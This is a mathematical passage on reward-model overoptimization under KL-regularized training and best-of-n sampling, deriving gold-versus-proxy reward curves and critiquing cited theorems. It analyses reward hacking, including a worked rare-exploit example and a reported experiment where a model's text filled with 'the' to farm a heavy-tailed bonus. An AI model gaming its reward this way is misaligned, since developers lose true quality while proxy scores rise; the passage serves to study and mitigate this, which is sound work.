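Trained models often behave differently from the tilt. Dymetman starts from reports that training on checkable rewards raises accuracy on a single try but lowers the chance that at least one of many tries succeeds, sometimes to below the base model's level. The tilt raises the success rate R on every prompt that the base policy sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. On each prompt, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − R)^k, which rises with R. So if training lowers that chance below the base model's, the trained policy is not the tilt.

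Dymetman's explanation is that a network may be unable to represent the filtered model, which has to spread probability over all correct answers in the right proportions. A policy that recites one correct answer is easy to represent. When β is small, the objective depends almost entirely on accuracy, so this policy can score highest among those the network can represent. This happens in a small example with 27 three-token sequences, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the policy sees only the preceding token when it picks the last one. The base model is correct about 35% of the time. At t = 5, the optimized policy puts 97% of its probability on three sequences, and at t = 10 it puts 97% on one.

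The example makes the collapse look worse than it is. Of the policies in this restricted class, the one that best covers the filtered model, as measured by KL(filtered‖π), is correct only 39% of the time, so the collapse greatly improves accuracy. A large language model is also far less constrained than a policy that conditions only on the previous token. It is more worrying that Dymetman still saw collapse without the restriction when gradient ascent started from the base model at a large t. The collapse was much milder when gradient ascent started from the solution for a moderate t.

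### Ranks in place of scores

Developers can avoid guessing the score distribution by replacing each score with its rank u, the share of base outputs for the same prompt that score no higher. If ties are negligible, ranks are uniform on [0, 1] whatever the distribution of the original scores, so the uniform formulas hold for every prompt and reward model.

The expected rank is also the policy's win rate, the probability that its output beats a fresh one from the base policy. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that tilting by rank therefore gives the highest possible win rate for a given divergence. Again ignoring ties, this maximum is 86% at 1 nat and 95% at 2 nats for all models.

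*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses ranks because they make Z known exactly, as β(e^(1/β) − 1). Developers can then fit the tilt by ordinary regression on single scored answers, whereas direct preference optimization needs pairs so that Z cancels. Estimating Z from samples would be impractical for raw scores: Matrenok and colleagues estimate that standard Gaussian scores at β = 0.1 would require about 10⁴⁰ samples. The plain variance formula implies even more, since the variance of exp(10·r) is about 3 × 10⁴³ times its squared mean. On LeetCode programming problems, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for direct preference optimization.

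Ranking the scores changes the tilt, as does any change that preserves only their order, because ranking compresses the gaps between the top scores. With Gaussian scores and a tilt of 2 nats, the probability of an output at the 99.99th percentile is multiplied by a factor 16 times as large as for one at the 99th. With ranks, and the tilt strength adjusted to give 2 nats again, the factor is only 1.2 times as large. A policy tilted by rank therefore barely distinguishes between outputs in the top percent. This is a disadvantage if the reward model scores exceptional outputs accurately, but a safeguard if it doesn't.

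Best-of-n is indifferent to the conversion. It compares scores only to see which is highest, so any transformation that preserves their order leaves the choice unchanged. An output of rank u wins if the other n − 1 draws all rank below it, which multiplies its base probability by

n·u^(n−1) = n·exp((n − 1)·log u).

This is an exponential tilt whose reward is log u and whose penalty is β = 1/(n − 1), as Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, observe. The general formulas apply to it directly. For the reward log u, ψ(t) = −log(1 + t), and setting t = n − 1 gives

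D = log n − (n − 1)/n,

the standard expression for the divergence of best-of-n. The expected rank is n/(n + 1).

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n less prone to reward hacking than the tilt on raw scores, partly because log u penalizes bad outputs heavily and adds little reward for the very best. They also warn that a large enough n will still overoptimize the reward model.

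How close best-of-n comes to the ordinary tilt depends on the scores. Best-of-19 has a divergence of 2.00 nats when ties are negligible, which allows a direct comparison, again with a standard deviation of 1:

| Scores | Gain from the tilt | Gain from best-of-19 | KL from best-of-19 to the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0.001 |
| Gaussian | 2.00 | 1.84 | 0.31 |
| Exponential | 3.50 | 2.55 | 0.74 |

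With uniform scores, best-of-n matches the exponential tilt almost perfectly, because log u is nearly linear close to u = 1, where a strong tilt concentrates probability. With exponential scores, best-of-n achieves less than three quarters of the available gain.

These gaps are consistent with the finding of Yang and colleagues that best-of-n and the tilt converge as outputs get longer, because that result concerns divergence per token, and a gap of a third of a nat is negligible when spread over hundreds of tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the analysis to models whose tokens depend on earlier ones, where the logarithm of a matrix's largest eigenvalue replaces ψ per token. For finite n, Mroueh proves a bound on the gap when rewards are bounded, but it contains the exponential of t times the width of the reward range. For scores uniform on an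 interval of length 1 and a tilt of 2 nats, the bound is several billion nats.

Ties can make the standard formula for the divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, too large. Mroueh shows that the formula is an upper bound, with equality when scores are continuous and no two outputs share a score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence is log 2 − h(2^(−n)), where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. This never exceeds log 2, although the formula grows without limit. The same is true of the fair coin, where at n = 10 the formula gives 1.40 nats and the true figure is 0.69. Using the standard formula to plot best-of-n on a checkable task therefore makes it look much less efficient than it is. With a right-or-wrong reward and random tie-breaking, best-of-n lies exactly on the frontier, since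 it too leaves the correct outputs in their base proportions.

### Best-of-Poisson

For ranks, the best-of-Poisson method of Khalaf and colleagues gets closer to the tilt than best-of-n does. Let m be the mean of the Poisson-distributed number of draws that it adds to the first. The chance that the winner ranks no higher than u is the chance u that the first draw does, times the chance e^(−m(1−u)) that none of the others exceeds u. Differentiating the product gives the density

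(1 + m·u)·e^(m(u−1)).

The exponential factor is the same as in a tilt of strength m, and the factor in front of it varies slowly. Matching the expected rank at large m gives t ≈ m + 1, which is also the average number of draws. This near match explains why the extra divergence for uniform scores is small, at most 0.007 nats, as reported in the previous section.

Each answer takes t ≈ e^(D+1) draws, which is about 20 at 2 nats, 1,100 at 6 nats and 60,000 at 10 nats, so this sampling method can replace training only for fairly mild tilts.

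The assumption of uniform scores matters more than Khalaf and colleagues allow. They write that it loses little generality because anyone can convert scores to ranks, which is true if the goal is win rate. But best-of-Poisson, like best-of-n, uses only the order of the scores, so it approximates the tilt on ranks even when developers care about the raw reward. With Gaussian or exponential scores, no choice of m makes it match the tilt that a KL penalty on the raw reward would produce.

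### Averaging over prompts

Everything so far concerns a single prompt. In practice, as Yang and colleagues note, researchers plot the average reward over many prompts against the average divergence. Suppose scores are Gaussian on every prompt, with a variance σ² that differs between prompts, and training uses one β throughout. Each prompt gains σ²t at a cost of σ²t²/2 nats. Averaging both and eliminating t gives

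average gain = √(2D × mean of σ²),

where D is now the average divergence. The square-root law survives, with the mean variance in place of the variance.

If every prompt instead had the same divergence D, each would gain σ√(2D), and the average gain would be √(2D) times the mean of σ. This is smaller than the average gain under a shared β unless all prompts have the same spread, because the mean of σ never exceeds the square root of the mean of σ². With half the prompts at σ = 0.5 and half at σ = 1.5, an average divergence of 2 nats gives an average gain of 2.24 under a shared β and 2.00 under equal divergence. The shared β produces a divergence of 3.6 nats on the prompts with σ = 1.5, where outputs differ more in quality, and 0.4 nats on the others.

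Ranking scores within each prompt removes this advantage. Every prompt then has the same uniform score distribution, so a shared β produces the same divergence on all of them. The policy moves as far on a prompt where all answers are about equally good as on one where they differ widely in quality. Balashankar and colleagues nevertheless report that ranking reduces reward hacking and improves win rates in their experiments. Win rate counts narrow and wide wins equally, so it would not reflect this drawback.

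Pooling the scores from all prompts into one histogram and computing the curve from it overstates what training can achieve. The pooled variance is the mean variance within prompts plus the variance of the average score between prompts. Training cannot exploit the second part, because the policy determines only the outputs and users choose the prompts. If average scores in the last example varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 2, the pooled variance would be 1.25 + 4 = 5.25. The Gaussian formula would then give a gain of 4.58 at 2 nats, about twice the true 2.24.

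Pooling computes ψ by averaging Z over prompts and then taking the logarithm. The correct curve comes from taking the logarithm for each prompt and then averaging, which always gives a smaller or equal value. Pooling can also produce a fat tail that no single prompt has. Suppose scores on every prompt are Gaussian with mean zero, and their variances follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The pooled scores then follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails. Its ψ is infinite from t = √2 upward, so one would conclude from the pooled scores that training with β below 0.7 has no optimum. In fact, the true average curve is √(2D) at every divergence D.

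With right-or-wrong rewards, pooling prompts underestimates the KL divergence needed for perfect accuracy. If the base policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the pooled success rate is 50%, which suggests that log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats are needed. The correct figure is the average of log(1/p) over the prompts, where p is the base policy's success rate on each prompt. This average is 1.20 nats, nearly all of it from the hard half. A single prompt that the base policy can never solve would make the average infinite, and no β would raise the success rate on that prompt.

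## Gold reward curves under assumed joint distributions

Expected proxy reward rises with tilt strength. For a given distribution of proxy reward under the base policy, whether expected gold reward also rises depends only on the mean gold reward at each proxy reward value.

### The conditional gold mean

The factor exp(t·r(y)) depends on an output only through its proxy score. Two outputs with the same score therefore keep their relative probabilities, and the average gold reward among outputs with score s stays where it was under the base policy. This average is the conditional gold mean:

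m(s) = E_π0[ g(y) | r(y) = s ].

The tilt changes only how often each score occurs, so expected gold reward is the tilted average of m:

G(t) = E_πt[g] = E_π0[ m(r)·exp(t·r) ] / Z.

The factor exp(t·r)/Z averages 1 under the base policy, so subtracting G(0) leaves a covariance:

G(t) − G(0) = Cov_π0( g, exp(t·r)/Z ).

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this identity, as do Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) in *Steered Not Stirred*. The identity involves only outputs of the base policy, so a developer can in principle forecast the gold curve before any training by scoring a sample of those outputs with both rewards.

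Differentiating G(t) with the quotient rule gives E_πt[g·r] − E_πt[g]·E_πt[r], or

G′(t) = Cov_πt(g, r).

For g = r this is the variance formula for the proxy. Dividing by D′(t) = t·Var_πt(r) gives the gain per nat:

dG/dD = β · Cov_πt(g, r) / Var_πt(r).

The ratio on the right is the slope of the least-squares line for predicting gold reward from proxy reward among the tilted policy's outputs. At the base policy, the covariance is ρ·σ_g·σ, where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards and σ_g and σ are the gold and proxy standard deviations. For a small tilt, the gold gain is therefore about ρ·σ_g·√(2D). With a correlation of 0.5, a KL divergence of half a nat raises gold reward by about half a standard deviation.

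Gold reward peaks where its covariance with the proxy reward, under the tilted distribution, changes from positive to negative. Khalaf and colleagues derive the same condition for soft best-of-n, a sampling method that draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(t × proxy reward). Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the peak numerically, using a sample of outputs scored on both rewards.

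In the three-output example, the covariance between gold and proxy reward can change sign. Suppose B has a gold reward of 1, and A and C have a gold reward of 0. G(t) is then the probability of B, and the covariance is that probability times 1 − R(t). Gold reward peaks when the expected proxy reward R(t) reaches 1, at t = 0.65 and a divergence of 0.22 nats. B then has a probability of 0.31, up from 0.25.

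If m(s) never decreases, the covariance can't be negative, because whenever two independent draws from π_t have different proxy scores, the one with the higher score has an equal or higher m(s). Overoptimization under the tilt therefore requires m(s) to decrease somewhere.

### Error that is independent of gold

Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus an error e that is independent of it under the base policy, and let ψ_g and ψ_e be the cumulant generating functions of the two parts, both finite at t. Since r = g + e, the exponential splits into two factors:

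G(t) = E[g·exp(t·g)]·E[exp(t·e)] / ( E[exp(t·g)]·E[exp(t·e)] ) = ψ_g′(t).

The error cancels, leaving the gold reward that the developer would get by optimizing gold directly at the same β. This reward never falls as β decreases. Both results hold for errors of any size, provided ψ_e is finite.

The cost of the error is in the divergence. Because ψ = ψ_g + ψ_e, the divergence is also a sum,

D(t) = [t·ψ_g′(t) − ψ_g(t)] + [t·ψ_e′(t) − ψ_e(t)].

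The first bracket is the divergence needed when optimizing gold directly. The second is the additional divergence from selecting outputs with favorable errors. For Gaussian gold and error, the gold gain is σ_g²·t = ρ·σ_g·√(2D), so the small-tilt formula is exact. If the error has the same variance as gold, the policy needs twice as much divergence as direct optimization to reach a given gold reward, and at a given divergence it achieves 71% of the gold gain. Half of the measured gain in proxy reward is then error. When large errors are rare, selecting for them can account for nearly all of the divergence.

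Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that m(s) is a straight line with slope σ_g²/(σ_g² + σ_e²) in this Gaussian case. They conclude that such noise alone can't explain the falling gold curves in their experiments.

A fall in m(s) is necessary for overoptimization but not sufficient. With other error distributions, m(s) can fall steeply while G(t) keeps rising. Suppose gold reward is standard normal and the proxy equals gold reward plus a 6-point bonus that each output receives or not by an independent coin flip. A proxy score of 2.5 then usually belongs to a good output without the bonus, and a score of 3.5 to a bad output with it, so m drops from 2.2 to −2.2 between these scores. The tilted policy's expected gold reward is still G(t) = t, which rises steadily with t.

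Because of the cancellation, proxy errors reduce gold reward at a fixed β only if they depend on gold, for example by being more favorable to bad outputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the gold reward lost by optimizing the proxy instead of gold at the same β. They conclude that the loss grows with the size of the error and as the penalty decreases, because the formula contains the exponential of error/β. But the formula gives a loss of zero at every β when the error is independent of gold.

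### A conditional gold mean that bends downward

The simplest dependence that produces a peak is a quadratic one. Let the proxy be standard normal and

m(s) = a·s − b·s²,

with a and b positive, so that each further point of proxy reward is worth less gold than the last and eventually reduces it. Under the tilt, scores have mean t and variance 1, so s² averages t² + 1. Hence G(t) = a·t − b·(t² + 1). Subtracting G(0) = −b and using t = √(2D),

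gain = a·√(2D) − 2b·D.

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of this form to gold reward under best-of-n sampling. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when D = 12.5 nats (β = 0.2) and returns to zero at D = 50 nats.

With these numbers, outputs from the base policy provide little evidence about the fall. The function m(s) peaks at a score of 5, which the base policy exceeds about once in 3.5 million outputs. A developer with 1,000 labeled outputs, few of which score above 3, could see m(s) flattening but would have to extrapolate to predict whether it later falls or levels off. G(t) at small β depends on which of these happens.

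### A rare exploit

The proxy can also equal the gold reward on almost all outputs. In an invented example, 99.99% of base outputs have standard normal proxy scores and gold reward equal to the proxy. The remaining 0.01% exploit the reward model. Their proxy scores are normal with mean 4 and variance 1, but their gold reward is −1.

The tilt multiplies the odds of an exploit by exp(4t). If p is the tilted share of exploits, the honest outputs average t, so

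G(t) = (1 − p)·t − p.

| t | Exploit share p | Expected proxy reward | Expected gold reward | Divergence D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 1.73 | 9% | 2.10 | 1.48 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 23% | 2.92 | 1.31 | 3.58 |
| 3 | 94% | 6.77 | −0.77 | 12.96 |

Gold reward stays within 0.03 of proxy reward up to t = 1. It peaks at a KL divergence of about 2 nats, when exploits make up 9% of outputs, and falls back to zero at about 9 nats. Proxy reward rises faster after t = 1 because high-scoring exploits add to it, so a developer watching only the proxy would see faster improvement just as gold reward starts to fall.

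The correlation between proxy and gold under the base policy is 0.999, so a high correlation does not protect against exploits here. Searching base outputs for exploits wouldn't help much either, since a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none.

Best-of-n does far better on this example. It can return an exploit only if one is among its n draws, which happens with probability at most n × 0.0001. For n = 1,000, this is at most 10%, and expected gold reward is about 2.9 at a divergence of 5.9 nats, compared with 0.8 for the tilt at about the same divergence. The tilt has a higher proxy reward because it puts more probability on the exploits. This supports the conjecture of Sessa and colleagues that best-of-n is less prone to reward hacking than the tilt on raw scores, at least when exploits are rare and score very high.

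### How many times gold reward can turn

In both examples, G(t) has one peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that would generalize this. Under it, expected gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one interior extremum as optimization strengthens. They call the result the inevitability of reward hacking, although it also allows gold reward to improve steadily.

The theorem places two conditions on the optimization method. Stronger optimization must shift probability toward higher scores, so that the ratio of the new density to the old rises with the score. The derivative of the log-density with respect to the method's parameter must also rise with the score. The exponential tilt, best-of-n and best-of-Poisson all satisfy both conditions. The gold reward must be bounded and non-negative, but it can have any relationship to the proxy.

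A sine wave is a convenient test. Let the proxy be standard normal and let m(s) = 1 + sin(ωs), which stays between 0 and 2. Tilted scores are normal with mean t and variance 1, and averaging a sine over them shrinks it without changing its frequency:

G(t) = 1 + exp(−ω²/2)·sin(ωt).

All the theorem's conditions hold, but this curve changes direction infinitely often, so the theorem as stated is false. With ω = 1, gold reward rises from 1 to 1.61 at 1.2 nats, falls to 0.39 at 11.1 nats, and rises back to 1.61 at 30.8 nats.

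The failure doesn't need a sine wave or Gaussian scores. Suppose the best 0.1% of outputs by proxy score are truly good, with a gold reward of 1, and the rest of the top tenth are worthless outputs that fool the reward model. Outputs between the median and the 90th percentile are good, and the bottom half are worthless. The expected gold reward of best-of-n is then

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The gold reward rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45, and recovers to 0.63 at n = 1,000. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the slightly higher reward at n = 1,000.

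The gap is in the appendix proof. For the tilt, the derivative of gold reward is G′(t) = E_πt[g·(r − R(t))]. When g is non-negative, the expression inside the average changes sign once, at the score R(t). The proof then applies a variation-diminishing theorem, under which the average of a fixed function over the tilted scores can't change sign more times in t than the function does in s. But the function here changes with t, because its crossing point R(t) moves up as the tilt strengthens, so the theorem doesn't limit the sign changes of G′(t). Requiring g to be non-negative can't repair the argument, since adding a constant to gold reward doesn't move its turning points.

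The missing condition concerns m. If m(s) has at most one turning point, so does G(t). This follows from a theorem of Karp, Vishnyakova and Zhang (2024), in *Unimodality preservation by ratios of functional series and integral transforms*, because G(t) is a ratio of two integrals of the kind they study. For a single-peaked m, the proof is short. Pick any level c and consider

H(t) = E_π0[ (m(r) − c)·exp(t·r) ],

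which has the same sign as G(t) − c. Since m has one peak, m(s) − c is at most negative, then positive, then negative again, with sign changes at two scores, s1 and s2.

Multiplying H by exp(−s1·t) does not change its zeros. Differentiating the product puts a factor of (r − s1) inside the average, which reverses the sign below s1 and removes the first sign change. Repeating both steps with s2 removes the other. The function inside the average then never changes sign, so the average has no zeros. By Rolle's theorem, each differentiation reduces the number of zeros by at most one, so H has at most two.

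At very large t, the highest scores dominate H and make it negative. If G(t) fell and then rose again, it would be above some level c, then below it, then above it again. H would then have two zeros, plus a third where it finally turns negative, but it can have at most two. G(t) therefore has no trough. The same argument with the signs reversed covers an m with a single trough. Levels that m crosses only once are easier to handle.

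The order of the signs matters in this proof. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) uses a definition from a 1981 paper by Brown and colleagues, under which a function has at most one local extremum if it crosses every level at most twice. A curve that rises from 2 to 3, falls to 0 and then rises to 1 meets this condition but has both a peak and a trough. Karp and colleagues exclude it by also requiring the signs to come in the same order at every level with two crossings.

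They also need a stronger property of the optimization method than the theorem of Khalaf and colleagues assumes. For any three tilt strengths t and any three scores s, each in increasing order, the 3×3 matrix of values exp(t·s) must have a determinant of the same sign. The same must hold for the 2×2 matrices formed from pairs, which alone corresponds to the condition in the flawed theorem. The exponential has this property for square matrices of every size, as *The classification of term structure shapes in the two-factor Vasicek model* (2019) notes when using it to limit the possible shapes of interest-rate curves. The property was already in the statistics literature, but *Growth-Optimal E-Variables and an extension to the multivariate Csiszár-Sanov-Chernoff Theorem* (2024) remarks that the notion behind it "seems to have been largely forgotten".

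For Gaussian scores with variance 1, the result extends to any number of turns. Tilting shifts the mean of these scores, so G′(t) = E_πt[m′(r)], where m′ is the slope of m. By a version of the variation-diminishing theorem in *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021), as the mean varies, the average of a bounded function over such scores changes sign no more often than the function itself. So if m′ is bounded, G(t) can't turn more often than m(s).

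For best-of-n, *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for every score distribution without ties, with the average gold reward at each rank in place of m(s). An extra draw changes the result only if it scores higher than the current best, so its expected effect on gold reward is a weighted sum of the changes in average gold reward between ranks. A larger n puts relatively more weight on the highest ranks. If average gold reward rises with rank and then falls, no draw after the first harmful one can therefore raise expected gold reward, and it is optimal to stop just before that harmful draw.

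Averaging smooths out fine detail in m(s). In the sine example, the factor exp(−ω²/2) is 0.61 at ω = 1 but only 0.01 at ω = 3, where a full wave spans about two standard deviations of the score. Bumps much narrower than the spread of the tilted scores hardly appear in G(t). Gold reward can noticeably change direction more than once only if m(s) rises and falls over wide ranges of scores. A single peak is therefore a reasonable working assumption, but developers should check it against data.

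HedgeTune looks for a point where the derivative of gold reward is zero, and it assumes there is at most one. If there are several, it may return a minor peak or a trough. Khalaf and colleagues also use the slope of gold reward at the lowest and highest ranks to predict whether gold reward will improve, decline, or peak. However, its initial direction depends on the covariance across all base outputs, not on the slope at the lowest rank. If gold reward rises at a constant rate over the bottom tenth of ranks and falls at the same rate over the rest, their rule predicts an initial improvement, but best-of-n does worse than the base policy for every n ≥ 2.

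Gui and colleagues point out that averaging over prompts can also add turning points. If easy prompts peak early and hard prompts peak late, the average curve can turn several times even if each prompt's curve turns only once. The same can happen with the tilt when all prompts share one β.

### How the error distribution shapes the conditional gold mean

Choosing m(s) directly, as in these examples, does not explain its shape. Gui and colleagues derive the shape from assumptions about the error. They assume that gold reward is bounded and that the error is independent of it, then examine what a very high score s implies about gold reward.

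Such a score needs some combination of high gold and a large favorable error. Let λ(x) be the rate at which the log-density of the error falls at x, in nats per unit. An output with one more unit of gold needs one unit less of error to reach the same score, which makes that score more likely by about λ(s) nats. If λ(x) approaches a constant λ as x grows, gold rewards among outputs with very high scores follow their base distribution multiplied by exp(λ·g) and renormalized. This is an exponential tilt of gold with strength λ, and so

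m(s) → ψ_g′(λ).

| Error distribution | Limit of λ(x) | What m(s) approaches at high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Infinite | The highest possible gold reward |
| Laplace with scale b | 1/b | A plateau at ψ_g′(1/b) |
| Student-t, Pareto or log-normal | 0 | The average gold reward of the base policy |

Gold reward can plateau at a low value. If half of the base policy's answers are correct, gold reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the error in the score is Laplace with scale 1, then the odds of a correct answer at high scores approach e to 1. Even the strictest selection by score therefore can't raise accuracy above about 73%.

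With a Laplace error, ψ_e(t) is finite only for t below 1/b, and in that range G(t) = ψ_g′(t). As t approaches 1/b, the divergence grows without bound, but gold reward under the tilt approaches ψ_g′(1/b), which is also the plateau of m(s). For the distributions in the last row, ψ is infinite at every positive t, so the tilt doesn't exist.

At ordinary scores, whether m(s) can fall depends on whether the logarithm of the error density is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors. If it is concave, m(s) never falls, whatever the distribution of gold. For Gaussian errors, the slope of m(s) is the variance of gold among outputs with score s, divided by the variance of the error. If the logarithm isn't concave, Gui and colleagues prove that some two-valued gold reward makes m(s) fall somewhere. The coin-flip bonus is such an error, but G(t) = t in that example, so their condition for a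 rising m(s) is stricter than necessary for G(t) to rise.

### Errors that are larger for worse outputs

Gaussian errors become dangerous once their size depends on gold. Suppose an output with gold reward g has a Gaussian error with mean zero and variance v(g). Averaging exp(t·r) over the error gives exp(t·g + t²·v(g)/2), so the tilted policy has the same distribution of gold as if it had optimized

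g + t·v(g)/2

at the same β. The tilt in effect pays a bonus for unreliable scores, and the bonus grows with t. At a strong enough tilt, it outweighs gold itself, and the policy concentrates on outputs with the largest error variance. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n has the same limit as n grows. If the noisiest outputs are worse than average, optimizing hard enough ends up worse than not optimizing at all.

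Suppose half of the base outputs are good, with a gold reward of 1 and an error standard deviation of 0.5, and half are bad, with a gold reward of 0 and an error standard deviation of 1. The odds of a good output are then exp(t − 0.375·t²). The share of good outputs peaks at 66% when t = 1.33, at a divergence of only 0.5 nats. It returns to 50% at 2.2 nats and then falls toward zero, even though the proxy ranks a good output above a bad one 81% of the time.

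Gui and colleagues simulated this kind of error with gold rewards spread uniformly around zero, six levels of correlation between proxy and gold, and up to 512 draws. Gold reward was still rising at 512 draws at all six levels when the error was largest for the best outputs. When the error was largest for the worst outputs, gold reward peaked and then fell by a statistically clear margin at four of the six levels. The largest fall was 1.94 standard deviations of gold reward, which left best-of-n below random selection. In one of these four cases, the proxy still ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time.

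They also looked at the top of the curve for real reward models, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt. Across 13 reward models and five tasks, they compared the accuracy of the highest-scoring eighth of answers with the average for the same prompts. The top eighth was less accurate in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all of them on a code-generation benchmark. But 32 answers per prompt are too few to measure the top 1% or 0.01% of scores, and would almost certainly have missed a rare exploit.

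### Optimizing the conditional gold mean instead

If m(s) were known, a developer could avoid the fall in gold reward by using m(r(y)) as the reward. For any policy that reweights the base policy by proxy score alone, expected gold reward equals the average of m(r), so the earlier results on the reward–KL frontier apply with m(r) as the reward. Expected gold reward then never falls as t rises, and no other reweighting by score gives a higher value at the same divergence. In the three-output example where only B is good, tilting by m(r) gives B a probability of 0.57 at 0.22 nats, compared with 0.31 for tilting by the proxy.

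Sargood and colleagues apply this idea to several proxies at once. They fit a function that predicts gold from all the proxy scores on a small labeled set, then use its predictions to steer the model. They show that, for a weak tilt, the KL divergence between the tilt on gold and the tilt on the ideal prediction is about t²/2 times the variance of gold that the proxies leave unexplained. Reducing this divergence requires more informative proxies, not a better fit.

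At a strong tilt, the method has the same problem seen with the quadratic curve and the rare exploit, because the fitted function must be accurate at scores that rarely appear in a labeled sample from the base policy. If it overestimates gold there, it becomes another proxy whose conditional gold mean falls.

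## What happens when reward errors are heavy-tailed

When errors are independent of gold reward and ψ is finite, the tilted policy achieves as much gold reward at a given β as optimizing gold reward directly would. Whether ψ is finite depends on how fast the base policy's upper tail shrinks.

### Where ψ is finite

Suppose a policy copies π0, except that it raises the total probability of scores above a high threshold s to c/s. Within the groups above and below s, outputs keep their relative probabilities. Expected reward then rises by at least about c, because a share c/s of the outputs now score s or more. The KL divergence is about

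(c/s)·log( (c/s) / P(r > s) ),

where P(r > s) is the base probability of a score above s. For very large s, each extra unit of expected reward costs about −log P(r > s)/s nats. For the usual families of distributions, the limit of this price is also t_max, the tilt strength at which ψ stops being finite.

| Upper tail of the scores | t_max | Penalties with an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded or Gaussian | Infinite | Every β > 0 |
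| Exponential or Laplace | Positive and finite | β above the floor 1/t_max |
| Lognormal, Pareto, or Weibull with shape below 1 | 0 | None |

In the middle row, as the exponential case showed, the objective has no upper limit if β is below the floor. A KL budget still works with purely exponential scores. The tilt's expected reward grows without bound as t approaches t_max, so for any given budget, some tilt has exactly that KL divergence.

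That can fail when the tail is slightly thinner than exponential. For example, if scores are at least 1 and have density proportional to e^(−s)/s³, then t_max = 1. At that limit the tilted density is 2/s³, and its mean is only 2, compared with 1.35 for the base. The divergence is 0.48 nats and ψ(1) = 1.52. No stronger tilt exists, so no tilt can use all of a budget of, say, 2 nats.

Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, solve this case while studying the worst expected profit of a portfolio whose true distribution lies within a given KL divergence of the assumed one. With the sign flipped to turn losses into rewards, the least upper bound on expected reward under a budget d is (d + ψ(t_max))/t_max, and no policy attains it. The identity from the section on exact curves shows why. At t = 1 it reads

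E_π[r] = KL(π‖π0) + ψ(1) − KL(π‖π_1).

With a KL budget of 2 nats, expected reward is therefore at most 3.52. No policy reaches this bound, because only π_1 could, and its expected reward is 2. But π_1 is heavy-tailed, so a policy that barely diverges from it can have an expected reward arbitrarily close to 3.52. Past 0.48 nats, the frontier is a straight line with slope 1, the minimum value of β.

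### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence

When the tail is heavy, the KL divergence needed per unit of reward tends to zero. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that for any heavy-tailed score distribution, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. Their proof uses the construction above. Its divergence is at most about (c/s)·log(1/P(r > s)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive multiple of s, so this bound tends to zero as s increases, while the gain in expected reward stays at c or more.

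For example, let P(r > s) = 1/s³ for s ≥ 1, a Pareto distribution with mean 1.5, and let c = 10. Scores above s average 1.5·s, so the gain is about 15. With s = 1,000, the policy produces such scores 1% of the time and its divergence is 0.15 nats. With s = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 outputs and its divergence is 0.0003 nats.

Breuer and Csiszár had already shown that if ψ is infinite on the relevant side of zero, any positive KL budget permits unlimited expected loss. Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) add in *What's in a ball?* that even an arbitrarily small KL budget around such a model admits distributions with an infinite mean. Kwa and colleagues apply the result to language models. If each output's probability changes by a factor that depends only on its reward, the KL divergence between the policies equals the divergence between their reward distributions, and a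 token-by-token model can represent the new distribution over outputs.

If gold reward has a light tail, the bound E_π[g] ≤ β·KL + β·ψ_g(1/β) limits how far a policy can raise it, and the possible gain over the base policy shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. This holds however error and gold reward are related. So when the proxy is heavy-tailed and gold reward is not, some policies have enormous proxy reward, almost no divergence and no more gold reward than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

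The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow, in which case gold might grow too. Reinforcement learning also has to sample an output before it can reinforce it, so it won't find the Pareto policy's one-in-10¹⁸ outputs unless it can approach them gradually. Kwa and colleagues ran a stress test that made a gradual approach easy. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared, and adjusted β during training to hold a KL target. The proxy reward passed 10⁹ and the text filled with "the".

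### Light-tailed, independent errors

In a companion theorem, Kwa and colleagues state that if gold and error are independent and light-tailed and gold has no upper limit, expected gold under the optimal policy grows without bound as β falls to zero. The printed proof is circular because it bounds expected gold from below by a sum that includes half of expected gold, then assumes that this half is infinite.

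The result does hold if ψ is finite at every t. Expected gold is then ψ_g′(t), as the previous section showed. For any level a, the average of exp(t·g) is at least P(g ≥ a)·exp(t·a), so

ψ_g(t)/t ≥ a + log P(g ≥ a)/t.

The last term goes to zero as t grows. Since ψ_g is convex and ψ_g(0) = 0, its slope at t is at least ψ_g(t)/t, so expected gold eventually comes close to or exceeds every a.

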